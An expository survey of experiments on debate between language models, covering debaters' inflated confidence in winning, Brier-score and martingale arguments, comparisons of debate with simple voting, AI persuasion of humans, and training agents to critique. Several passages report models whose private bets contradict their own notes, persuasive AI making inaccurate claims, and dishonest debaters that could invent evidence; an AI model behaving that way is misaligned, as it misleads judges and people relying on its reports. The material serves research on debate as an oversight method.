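A debater that has to defend its assigned answer cannot concede, so its speeches do not show whether it is losing. An experimenter can ask it privately how the debate is going. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) did this in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* and found that both opponents often expected to win and grew more confident after reading each other's arguments.

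### Debaters' bets on themselves

Prasad and Nguyen tested ten models from early 2025 or before, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, in debates on six policy motions adapted from a world championship for school debaters. Each side wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. In each round, the two sides wrote at the same time, so neither had seen the other's current speech. After each speech, the debater bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning and explained the bet in a private note.

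Each of the four set-ups had 60 debates, which gives 120 bets per round. The table shows the average bets and how often both sides finished above 75%.

| Set-up | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Both above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% of debates |
| Two copies of one model, told they were equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
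| Two copies, also told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | none |
| Two copies, told they were equally capable and shown each other's bets | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Telling the debaters that the odds were even brought the average opening bet to exactly 50%, but individual models still differed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash opened at 36% on average and GPT-4o mini at 57%. Some of the later 7-point rise could come from models that opened low moving up to the 50% stated in their instructions. If the two lowest models had risen only to 50%, that would explain about 2 of the 7 points.

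Prasad and Nguyen compare these results with an earlier study of American college debaters, who put their chances of winning at 65% on average. The students' estimates varied much more than the models' did, which may mean the students paid more attention to the particular debate. Prasad and Nguyen list training on human feedback and training data with many more successes than failures as possible causes of the models' overconfidence.

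### Why two opponents cannot both be right at 75%

Each debate has one winner and one loser. If all 200 debaters in 100 debates had claimed a 75% chance of winning, only half would have won.

When two opponents each claim a 75% chance of winning, at most one of them can be calibrated. If Alice wins 75% of her debates with Bob, her claim is accurate, but Bob wins only 25% and has overstated his chance by 50 points. However the wins are divided, the two overstatements average 25 points. In each debate, the winner's squared error is 0.0625 and the loser's is 0.5625, so their average Brier score is 0.3125, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by both saying 50%.

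A single debate in which both sides claim a 75% chance of winning is weaker evidence of a mistake if the debaters have different information. Each might have just written an excellent speech that the other has not read. But two calibrated debaters can both claim 75% in at most a third of their debates. If they do so in exactly a third and each wins half of those, each needs another third in which it alone claims 75% and always wins to bring its success rate up to 75%. Those three thirds account for all the debates. Different models both claimed 75% in 61.7% of their debates, nearly twice this limit.

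The upward drift is also a mistake. A debater should become less confident after reading a strong rebuttal and more confident after reading a weak one, but if it expects to be at 83% by the end, it should already be at 83%. The average confidence across both sides should therefore stay at 50% in every round. Aaronson's account of rational conversation also relies on current confidence equalling expected later confidence.

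None of this depends on knowing who won, which matters because the models that served as jurors were unreliable. They often disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. They also favoured the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time. A debater on that side who knew this could reasonably have bet 70% on winning, but its opponent should then have bet 30%.

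Debaters' confidence grew less when Prasad and Nguyen asked them to think through how their opponent might win as well as how they might win themselves. The average bet rose only from 67% to 70%. The debaters were still overconfident from the start, so the prompt mostly kept the debate from increasing their overconfidence. Telling debaters that their opponent was highly skilled, when it was really a copy of themselves, left the opening bets at about 64% and limited the rise to 6.7 points.

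### Winning a debate and being right

A debater's chance of winning is a different quantity from its credence in the claim it defends. A lawyer may expect to win a case while privately doubting the client's story, or expect to lose with a client who is innocent. The two are connected through the judge. Let c be the debater's credence in its claim and r the probability that the judge picks the true side, whichever side that is. Then:

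chance of winning = c × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r)

The human judges in the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues were right about 70% of the time after a debate (r = 0.7). Before such a judge, a debater that is 90% sure of its claim has a 66% chance of winning, and one that is completely certain has a 70% chance. A debater therefore can't justify an 83% bet on winning, however sure it is of its claim.

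Reading a debater's bet on winning as its credence in its assigned side would also give a false picture of how views change during a debate. At the start of the debates between different models, the side for the motion would seem to have a credence of 73% in the motion and the side against it 27%, a gap of 46 points. By the end the gap would be about 67 points. The debaters would seem to have moved further apart on the motion, although they had only become more confident of winning. An experimenter who wants to measure convergence in an assigned-side debate has to ask about the claim separately and make clear that the answer will not count against the debater.

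Even a private bet may not be candid. When the note accompanying a bet gave a numerical estimate, the bet conflicted with it in 17.6% of cases when copies of one model bet privately, and in 20.4% when they could see each other's bets. Prasad and Nguyen suspect that debaters sometimes bet strategically when the opponent can see the number, but the difference between the two rates is small, and at least half of the notes gave no numerical estimate.

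### Confidence after agreement

Confidence also grows when agents are free to change their answers and report their confidence in the answer itself. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) had two openly available models, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, work through 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model answered and stated its confidence, and the other looked for flaws. If they agreed, the exchange ended. Otherwise they argued for up to two more rounds, and either could switch answers.

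In one example, talent and hard work each help students get into elite institutions, and the two have a correlation of −0.66 among those admitted. The question is whether talent affects how hard a student works. DeepSeek-R1 first answered yes, treating the correlation as proof. Qwen3 replied that selection alone would produce this pattern, since a less talented student needs to work harder to get in. DeepSeek-R1 then changed its answer to no, which was correct.

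The models usually became more confident by the end of a debate, however it went. When the second model agreed at once, it was very confident even if the first had not been. A model that switched to its opponent's answer was often surer of it than it had been of its own. A model that kept its answer despite criticism lost no confidence.

Some of this increase was justified, because the answers improved. Qwen3's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% and DeepSeek-R1's from 78.0% to 87.5%. In 577 cases, debate corrected a wrong first answer that a model had given with more than 90% confidence. Agreement between two reasoners with different information should also raise the confidence of both, as in the earlier example of two independent clues. It is uncertain how much agreement should raise confidence here, because this version of DeepSeek-R1 was built on Qwen2.5, the predecessor of Qwen3, so the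 two models may share errors.

A model that switches sides needs very strong evidence to end up more confident in its new answer than it was in its old one. Suppose it starts 90% sure that the answer is no and ends 95% sure that it is yes. Its credence in yes has gone from 10% to 95%, which requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of (95/5) / (10/90) = 171. Pointing out a plain error in a formal problem could be evidence that strong, but a single argument about the origin of an epidemic rarely is.

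Vamosi and Forkert had also told the first speaker to be confident, because in trial runs the models expressed self-doubt and took too long. The instruction may have inflated the confidence scores, which never fell below 60%, but it does not fully explain why they were generally as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

Other experiments, with no reported instruction of this kind, had similar results. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, agents taking a general knowledge test reported an average confidence of 99.5 in right answers and 97.2 in wrong ones before debating. Debate can narrow this gap. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a Qwen model was 4.2 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones when it reviewed its work alone, but only 1.4 points more confident when it debated with copies of itself. Another model, Ministral, reported an average confidence of 98.1 after debating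 hard arithmetic problems, but got 14.4% of them right.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tested whether agents could tell if a source supported a statement. An agent's confidence in the second round had a correlation of 0.69 with its confidence in the first, but only 0.10 with whether it was right. Answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7.

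Confidence also rises when it is measured by token probabilities, so using them instead of stated confidence would not remove the problem. Agents in *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) argued about moral dilemmas and rated them on a five-point scale. The probability a model assigned to its chosen rating was higher at the end of the debate than at the start, whether or not the rating had changed.

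Inflated confidence also affects who wins the argument. Both models in *CRAwDAD* were more likely to give way to an opponent that reported higher confidence, and *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* also concludes that which agent has the higher confidence score strongly influences the outcome of a disagreement. Confident agents may have better arguments, and Vamosi and Forkert could not tell whether the models were responding to the argument or to the number. If they were responding to the number, and it is a poor guide to accuracy, then debates will often settle on the view of the more overconfident agent.

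### Arguing for and against a model's own view

Assigning sides forces some debaters to argue against the answer they would normally give. If that makes them less persuasive, debate inherently favors whatever the models already accept. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), a year before their study of the hundred scientific claims.

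Carro and colleagues started with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with some disputed matters of opinion such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's prior belief. Then they reworded the questions and discarded those on which any model changed its answer, which left 145. The remaining answers were stable, but this does not show that the models believed them in the way a person would, and the researchers call their own method relatively weak.

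The four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then debated one another before a less capable judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the main comparison, both debaters wrote at the same time, and each argued both sides of every question. Carro and colleagues scored them with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their prior belief than against it. The same was true when a model argued alone before the judge.

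Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another possible explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' views. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on these debates, regardless of who was arguing for it. Suppose a judge always picks the side it already favours, and a debater agrees with it on 80% of questions. The debater will win 80% of the debates in which it argues for its own view and 20% of those in which it argues against it, even if its arguments are equally good in both. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's prior beliefs probably had a large influence on its decisions.

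Carro and colleagues' comparison of individual arguments fits this explanation. They gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same question, one for the debater's prior belief and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence and attacked the other side more. The position that lost more often therefore had the better-rated arguments, as one would expect if the judge was responding more to the conclusion than to the argument. Carro and colleagues suggest instead that defending a position one rejects takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, though they doubt how far the comparison holds for models.

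Speaking order also affected who won. In a separate set of debates, the two sides took turns, so the second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument and had the last word. The second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings of models. Having both sides write simultaneously, as most earlier experimenters did, removes this advantage.

The second speaker may have had another advantage in these debates. Before each one, a debater read a description of a judge who held the opposite belief to its own, then chose its side, often switching to the described judge's. Its opponent then had to argue the side the switching debater had originally favoured. The actual judge had no such personality and may well have favoured that side too. If the debater that chose its side usually spoke first, some of the second speaker's success came from arguing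 the more popular position.

The study used matters of opinion, so it cannot show whether debaters are more persuasive when they are right. On a factual question, if every available model has learned the same mistake, the debater assigned to defend it will be arguing for its prior belief, and any advantage this gives will help the wrong side.

### How AI out-persuades human experts

A much larger set of experiments, with human listeners, suggests that AI persuades mainly through the amount of information it provides. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a person or an AI system tried to change the listener's attitude to a British policy. Listeners rated their attitude from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI systems included Claude Opus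 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders included debaters who had competed at world championships, had researched the issues in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses.

AI moved listeners about 14 points more than a neutral conversation did, and 6 points more than the champion debaters did. Practice against the AI, with feedback, narrowed the debaters' gap to about 4 points. An AI message normally had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. To find out what explained the AI's remaining advantage, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI systems to human speed and length. Those systems did no better than the coached debaters.

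The limits also reduced the number of checkable factual claims in an AI conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference in persuasive effect between people and AI.

This is good evidence that volume matters, but it does not isolate the effect of the number of claims, because the limits also changed length and speed. The trend also rests on only 13 groups. The result does not explain why more claims persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues consider that each claim might add a little, that a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener, or that people treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. A listener who relies on the number of arguments can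 be persuaded without evaluating any of them.

Much of the effect was temporary. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI also had a larger short-term effect on behaviour than humans did. In a test with real money, it increased donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

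These experiments resemble consultancy more than debate because the AI had no opponent. AI's advantage may be smaller against one. In *This House Debates AI*, the older model Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters and won 51.2% of the verdicts. The comparison is only suggestive, because that model is weaker than the ones Hackenburg and colleagues used, and the raters judged a contest rather than reporting a change in their own views.

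Giving two AI debaters the same word limit would remove this difference in output, but the number of claims could still distort the debate, because making a claim usually takes fewer words than refuting it. A debater that fills its speeches with brief claims can leave its opponent unable to answer most of them, and a judge may count the unanswered ones as points won. Rootclaim complained of a similar advantage when it said its COVID-19 debate rewarded memorized knowledge.

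### Whether persuasiveness tracks truth

The experiments with human listeners give little reason to think that a persuasive AI is an accurate one. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 89% for the total number of claims. Listeners could also barely detect falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had made things up.

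Trying to make a model more persuasive can make it less accurate. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Of eight persuasive strategies, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Training and prompting methods that increased persuasion also systematically lowered factual accuracy. In the 2026 experiments, true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Accuracy may fall because a model under pressure to produce more claims runs out of true ones that suit its case.

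Debate is supposed to expose false claims by giving an opponent a reason to challenge them. The best-known evidence that it can comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Model judges who read a debate were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers.

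Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive without using the correct answers. Each debater wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. They measured persuasiveness by how often judges chose a debater's side, and gave each model separate Elo ratings for arguing the correct answer and the incorrect one. In a debate between two copies of the same model, the judge's accuracy depends on the gap between those ratings:

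accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

An accuracy of 76% corresponds to a gap of about 200 points. If a debater improves by 100 points on both sides, the gap and the judge's accuracy stay the same. More persuasive debaters help the judge only if they improve more when defending the truth, which is what Khan and colleagues found. With a single adviser, however, selecting for persuasiveness helped advisers more when they argued for wrong answers, and judges became less accurate. This may be because developers had already trained the models to argue well for correct answers, leaving more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones.

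Persuasiveness tracked truth in debate but not in consultancy, though the experiment gave the honest debater considerable help. A tool marked every quotation that matched the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. A 900-word limit on the whole transcript kept either side from winning by writing more. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way of knowing. Even with verified quotations, when human judges made mistakes after a debate, it was usually because the honest debater had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations.

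Liu and colleagues found that persuasion can also exploit the cognitive biases of people judging a debate. This can help a false case as well as a true one.

Khan and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to debates in which the evidence is a large body of published research. In their experiment, the story determined the correct answer, so an exact quotation from it was evidence for that answer. A scientific paper can be wrong, and an exact quotation from it can repeat the error. In the dispute over whether the COVID-19 virus jumped from animals twice, a debater could have quoted the published odds of 99 to 1 word for word before the paper's correction. A tool that checks quotations would have marked this one as accurate, and only an opponent who knew about the coding error behind the odds could have explained the problem to the judge.

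## Debate compared with a simple vote

When agents have no assigned sides, an experimenter can take whichever answer most of them give. The experimenter can take this vote before the agents read one another's messages or after they debate, so the debate is worth running only if it makes the vote more accurate. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found that the vote before debate was usually about as accurate as the vote after it, or more accurate. They also proved that in a simple model of debate, an agent's expected belief in the right answer never changes.

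### Results on seven tests

Choi and colleagues gave seven tests to two small, openly available models, each run as a group of five copies. In the main format, which Du and colleagues introduced, every agent read all the others' answers before revising its own. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by one agent, by a vote without discussion, and by a vote after two rounds of debate.

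| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: one agent | Vote | Debate | Llama 3.1 8B: one agent | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 73.2 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| School word problems | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 73.9 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 37.9 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| Choosing how a text continues | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
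| Common sense | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 67.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 44.4 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Average | 72.0 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 |

Voting beat a single agent by about 5 points with Qwen and 10 with Llama, and debate produced only part of that gain. Longer debates did worse, with averages of 70.5% and 67.6% after five rounds.

The averages depend heavily on arithmetic, which suits voting. Agents that make mistakes probably arrive at different wrong numbers, so the right number can win with only two votes out of five. With arithmetic excluded, Qwen scores about the same with voting (73.2%) as with debate (73.4%), but Llama still scores 2.5 points higher with voting.

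Larger models gave similar results. Five copies of Qwen2.5-32B solved 94.3% of the word problems by voting and 94.0% after two rounds of debate. With three copies of GPT-4, the two methods were within about a percentage point of each other on all four tests that Choi and colleagues used. When the agents played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on the medical test and voting scored 82.4%, a difference of five questions.

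Earlier researchers reported that debate beat voting, but this may be partly because their software missed some answers. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers to the word problems with Du and colleagues' method, voting scored 67.0% and debate 75.3%. The software marked some correct answers wrong because it failed to find them in the text. When every agent had to state its final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%.

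### Why the expected belief stays constant

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues represent an agent's belief as a positive number for each possible answer, which works like a count of earlier votes for it. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities. To answer a question, the agent draws a set of probabilities from this distribution and then draws an answer according to them. Averaged over the possible sets of probabilities, the chance of each answer is its number divided by the total. An agent with 3 votes for the right answer and 2 for the only wrong one answers correctly 60% of the time. With 30 and 20 votes the chance would be the same, but new votes would change it less.

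After each round, the agent adds one vote to an answer for every agent that gave it, including itself. Let *a* be its votes for the right answer, *S* its total votes and *p* = *a*/*S* its belief in the right answer. Suppose it reads *n* answers, and the agents that wrote them have an average belief of *p* too. The agent can then expect *np* of the answers to be right. Its total will rise to *S* + *n* whatever they are, and since *a* = *pS*:

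expected new belief = (a + np) / (S + n) = (pS + np) / (S + n) = p

In the example with 3 and 2 votes, an agent that reads five answers expects three to be right and two to be wrong, which would take its votes to 6 and 4 and leave its belief at 60%. The actual number of right answers may differ from this average. If all five are right, its belief rises to 80%, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 30%.

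The proof requires a symmetry condition. For each agent, the agents whose answers it reads, including itself, must on average believe in the right answer exactly as strongly as it does. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition because they start with the same votes and add the same new ones. An agent that reads only its own earlier answers also meets it.

The condition can fail when agents read only some of the others. Choi and colleagues describe four identical agents in a ring, each starting with one vote for the right answer and one against. Each agent reads its own answer and those of its two neighbours. If only one agent answers correctly, its belief in the right answer and those of its neighbours move to 2/5, while the belief of the agent opposite, which never saw the right answer, drops to 1/5. In the next round, that agent's belief will rise on average because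 its neighbours have higher beliefs, and its neighbours' beliefs will fall on average because they read its answers. The average belief of all four is still not expected to change.

### Pólya's urn

The mathematics is closely related to a puzzle called Pólya's urn. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. In this comparison, red stands for the right answer, each draw is an agent giving an answer, and the extra ball is the vote that other agents add after reading it.

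After two draws, the urn has one, two or three red balls, each with probability 1/3, so the share of red is 25%, 50% or 75%. The average is still 50%. In general, after n draws, the number of red balls is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to n + 1.

Each new ball changes the share of red less as the urn fills. When the urn holds 100 balls, one more can change the share by at most one percentage point. The share settles, but it is as likely to settle between 80% and 90% as between 10% and 20%. Where it settles depends only on the luck of the early draws, though someone watching a single urn level off at 85% red might mistake that figure for a discovery.

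The urn also produces growing agreement. Suppose two people each draw a ball and put it back without adding another. At the start, their colours match half the time. Once the share of red balls has settled, they match two thirds of the time on average, because most urns then hold noticeably more balls of one colour. But across many urns, each person still draws red half the time. In the same way, agents that only count one another's answers can converge without becoming more accurate.

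Aaronson's rational reasoners also have credences that follow a martingale, yet they do learn. In the earlier example, a clue turns up 70% of the time if a claim is true and 30% if it is false. A reasoner who starts at 50% will move to 70% if the clue turns up and to 30% if it doesn't, and beforehand expects to stay at 50% on average. But if the claim is true, the reasoner's average credence after looking for the clue is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%. An observer who knew the answer would therefore expect the reasoner to move towards it. In the model of Choi and colleagues, even that observer would expect no movement, because the agents learn nothing about the question from one another.

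The model can also explain why debate might do slightly worse than an immediate vote. Suppose five agents choose between two answers, and each starts with 3 votes for the right one and 2 for the wrong one. If they vote at once, the majority is right 68.3% of the time, because independent mistakes partly cancel out. If they read one another's answers and then vote again, the majority is right 66.7% of the time. Each agent still has a 60% chance of being right on average, but an unlucky first round lowers the chances of all five together.

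### How well the model fits real debates

Choi and colleagues tested the theorem by running the next round of formal logic debates five times from the same point. The agents' average accuracy changed by at most 2.3 percentage points, close to the predicted change of zero.

They also describe average accuracy as essentially flat throughout debates, but their figures support this on only some tests. Qwen stayed at about 80% on medicine for five rounds, but fell steadily from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. On arithmetic, the series starts at 54.0%, although a Qwen agent working alone scored 81.4%. If the series begins after the first exchange of answers, as it seems to, that exchange caused much of the drop. Agents that became less accurate by reading one another's answers did not follow a martingale either.

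A more basic limitation is that agents in the model respond only to how many agents gave each answer. A proof counts the same as a guess, so the model leaves out the main way debate is supposed to help, which is by letting agents weigh each other's reasons. The theorem shows that exchanging answers is not enough, but it doesn't settle whether exchanging reasons would help.

Choi and colleagues tried to steer debates towards correct answers. In one version, any agent that gave the right answer had to keep it for the rest of the debate. Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% by voting, but this version requires knowing the answers in advance. They also tested two practical versions, one in which agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority and one in which they switched to the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both brought the two-round average to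 about 76%, roughly the same as the original vote without a debate.

### A proof that debate can beat a vote

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) proved that, under different assumptions, the final result of a debate is more likely to be right than the initial majority vote. In their model, agents are uncertain how to interpret the question. Each interpretation makes some responses more likely than others, so an agent can use Bayes' rule to work out which interpretation a response supports. This breaks the martingale because responses now count as evidence, and some are better evidence than others.

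Hu and colleagues make assumptions that favour the truth from the start. The correct interpretation must lead to more right answers than any other, and the question itself must be more probable under it. No agent may rule it out in advance, and at least one opening response must support it over the alternatives. They also assume that the agents' responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed. This is plausible in the first round but much less so later, when the agents have read the same messages.

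Hu and colleagues had seven copies of the same model debate for up to ten rounds, mostly on tasks that involved evaluating other answers. Debate beat voting in 15 of 22 combinations of model and test, tied in one and lost in six. The average gain was only 0.3 points, and most differences were smaller than the reported margins of error. Gemini 2.0 Flash, generally the most accurate model, did better with debate than with voting on all six tests, by 2.1 points on average and 4.1 at most. Llama 3.1 8B did 7.8 points worse with debate on a reasoning test. Unless such losses are due to chance, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must have failed in those cases.

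The debates also led agents to agree unanimously whether or not their answer was right. On one test of judging ability, the number of correct agents initially varied widely between groups, but by the second round the agents in most groups were either all correct or all wrong.

### Confidence that tracks correctness

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, kept the vote-counting model but weighted each answer by the confidence of the agent that gave it. Suppose six of ten agents give the right answer with a confidence of 8 out of 10, and the other four give a wrong one with a confidence of 6. The right answer then gets 48 points to the wrong one's 24, which is two thirds of the new weight instead of 60%. With this weighting, the agents' belief in the right answer tends to rise.

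The proof assumes that confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. If the agents with wrong answers were more confident, the same weighting would push the group towards the error. Because the confidence that existing models state often doesn't match how likely they are to be right, Zhu and colleagues trained their agents to report confidence more accurately and to consider other agents' confidence when revising their answers.

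The tests used five copies each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B over five rounds. Averaged over eight sets of results, debate with confidence beat a majority vote by 1.6 points for Qwen and 2.2 for Llama. But the voting agents had not received the debaters' extra training, which might have made their votes more accurate too. A better comparison is with agents that received similar training without the reward for accurate confidence. When both kinds of agent started from deliberately varied answers, the ones rewarded for accurate confidence scored 2.0 points higher with Qwen and 1.3 higher with Llama.

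### More varied starting answers

Zhu and colleagues varied the starting answers by generating ten answers to each question and choosing five that included as many different ones as possible. Compared with using five random answers, this raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

Choosing varied opening answers gives the debate a better starting point, but the agents still update by counting, so their beliefs remain a martingale, with no expected drift after the start. The better start also depends on the assumption that debates with more distinct opening answers end correctly at least as often. That assumption can fail on an easy question. If nine of ten answers are right, choosing for variety brings in the one wrong answer, and agents that only count votes become less likely to end up right.

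Starting debates with varied answers, without confidence training, beat majority voting by 1.2 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. Adding confidence training gave the largest advantage, about 2.5 points for each model. In ordinary debates, the number of different opening answers barely correlated with improvement (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

### Training agents to criticize

The most direct way to give reasons a role is to add an agent's own assessment of the arguments to the vote count. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, a different team from the one that studied rhetorical tricks, did this by letting each agent distribute a fixed number of extra votes after reading the others. If the agent gives the right answer a larger share of these votes than its current belief, the martingale breaks and the belief tends to rise:

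expected rise = m(q − p) / (S + m + n)

Here *m* is the number of extra votes, *q* is the expected share that goes to the right answer, and *n* is the number of answers read, each counting as one vote. Suppose an agent has 10 votes and a 60% belief in the right answer. It reads five answers and adds 2 votes of its own, giving an average of 80% of them to the right answer. Its expected belief rises by 2 × (0.8 − 0.6) / 17, or about 2.4 percentage points. If its critique favors the right answer by the same 20-point margin in the next round, the rise will be only 1.7 points, because the agent now starts with 17 votes instead of 10. The agents' answers also become more similar with each round, so their errors become correlated and voting helps less. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why debates often improve in the early rounds and later get worse.

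Researchers trained models on mathematics problems with known answers. A model first solved a problem several times, then read two of its own solutions and wrote a final answer. In the more successful version, one solution gave the model's most common answer and the other gave its second most common. The model received a reward for each correct answer, both in its first attempts and after reading the pair.

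The comparison models had ordinary training on the same problems, without self-debate. Five copies of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way averaged 54.2% on four mathematics tests by voting and 53.6% after one round of debate. With self-debate training, voting scored 56.7% and debate scored 61.6%, which is 4.9 points higher. Self-debate training also increased debate's advantage over voting from 0.1 to 3.5 points for the smaller Qwen3 model, and from 0.8 to 1.7 points for an older 3-billion-parameter model.

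These are the largest gains from debate among the training methods here, but they come from a narrow range of problems. Two of the four tests are competition papers with only 30 problems each, and each counts as much in the average as a test with 500. Trainers can also reward correct answers in mathematics because they have a reliable answer to check against, which they lack for a question like the origin of an epidemic. Training on mathematics would help with that question only if skill at criticizing proofs carried over to weighing early case reports.

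### Right answers that a vote misses

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the question of whether debate helps into whether any agent proposes the right answer and whether the group recognizes it, even if most agents gave another. Their term "recoverable headroom" means the share of questions on which at least one agent starts with the right answer but the majority is wrong. Debate gains accuracy when the group recovers those answers or finds right answers that no agent had at the start, and loses accuracy when the group abandons a right answer the majority already had.

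Their condition for a drift towards the truth is essentially the one in the critique model. The evidence that agents find in one another's reasoning must favour the right answer more strongly than their existing beliefs and the vote count do. Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving agents pairs of equally long arguments, one correct and one incorrect, with every mention of the answers removed. The correct arguments moved the agents further towards the right answer for both models and on both tests, so the agents were responding to something besides the number of votes.

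To increase the supply of right answers, Zhao and colleagues made many slightly different agents by adding small random changes to a model's internal numbers. They then selected four that tended to answer different questions correctly. The table gives average accuracy over eight sets of questions. The vote used 20 answers so that it took as much computation as a four-agent debate.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
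|---|---|---|
| Vote of 20 answers | 71.6% | 58.2% |
| Ordinary debate | 74.8% | 60.1% |
| Debate, agents selected without an answer key | 76.2% | 61.5% |
| Debate, agents selected with an answer key | 77.0% | 62.6% |

Even ordinary debate beat voting here, by 3.2 points for Qwen and 1.9 for OLMo. Much of Qwen's gain came from 60 questions about moral judgement, on which accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. Without those questions, debate's lead over voting shrinks to 0.8 points for Qwen and grows slightly to 2.4 for OLMo. In repeated runs with the same settings for every method, the selected agents scored 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than ordinary debaters.

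Part of a debate's advantage could come from how the experimenter chooses the final answer. Zhao and colleagues checked this by applying the same procedure, a vote followed by a model judge, before the debate and after each round. Across four groups of agents and five tests, accuracy was 76.5% before any discussion and 78.5% after three rounds, so the discussion itself added about 2 points.

Debate can make a group more accurate while eliminating right answers that some agents held at the start. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues used mathematics problems to select four Qwen agents, then gave them 300 questions from other subjects. At the start, the majority was right on 217 questions, and at least one agent was right on 252. After five rounds, the majority was right on 229, and no agent had the right answer to any of the other 71. The debate had therefore eliminated the right answer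 on at least 23 questions.

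## Why agents change their answers

An agent may change its answer during a debate because a peer's argument convinced it, because it went along with the majority, or just because someone asked it again. The final answers look the same in all three cases, so experimenters need to find out what the agent would have done without its peers before attributing the change to persuasion.

### Asking again without peers

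*Not All Flips Are Conformity* centers on this control. Five copies of GPT-4o separately answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in subjects from law to physics, and disagreed on 1,048 of them. Eight of those questions have no second-round data, leaving 1,040 questions and 5,200 cases, where a case is one agent's answer to one question.

The researchers then asked each agent each question again in three ways, always starting from its first answer. In the first, the agent saw only that answer and a request to reconsider. In the second, it also saw the other four agents' answers, and in the third, it saw their reasoning too. Agents changed their answers in 37.0% of cases when only asked to reconsider, 46.9% when they also saw the other answers, and 50.6% when they saw the reasoning as well. Without the first condition, the other agents would have seemed to cause all of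 these changes, even though agents changed more than a third of their answers without any new information.

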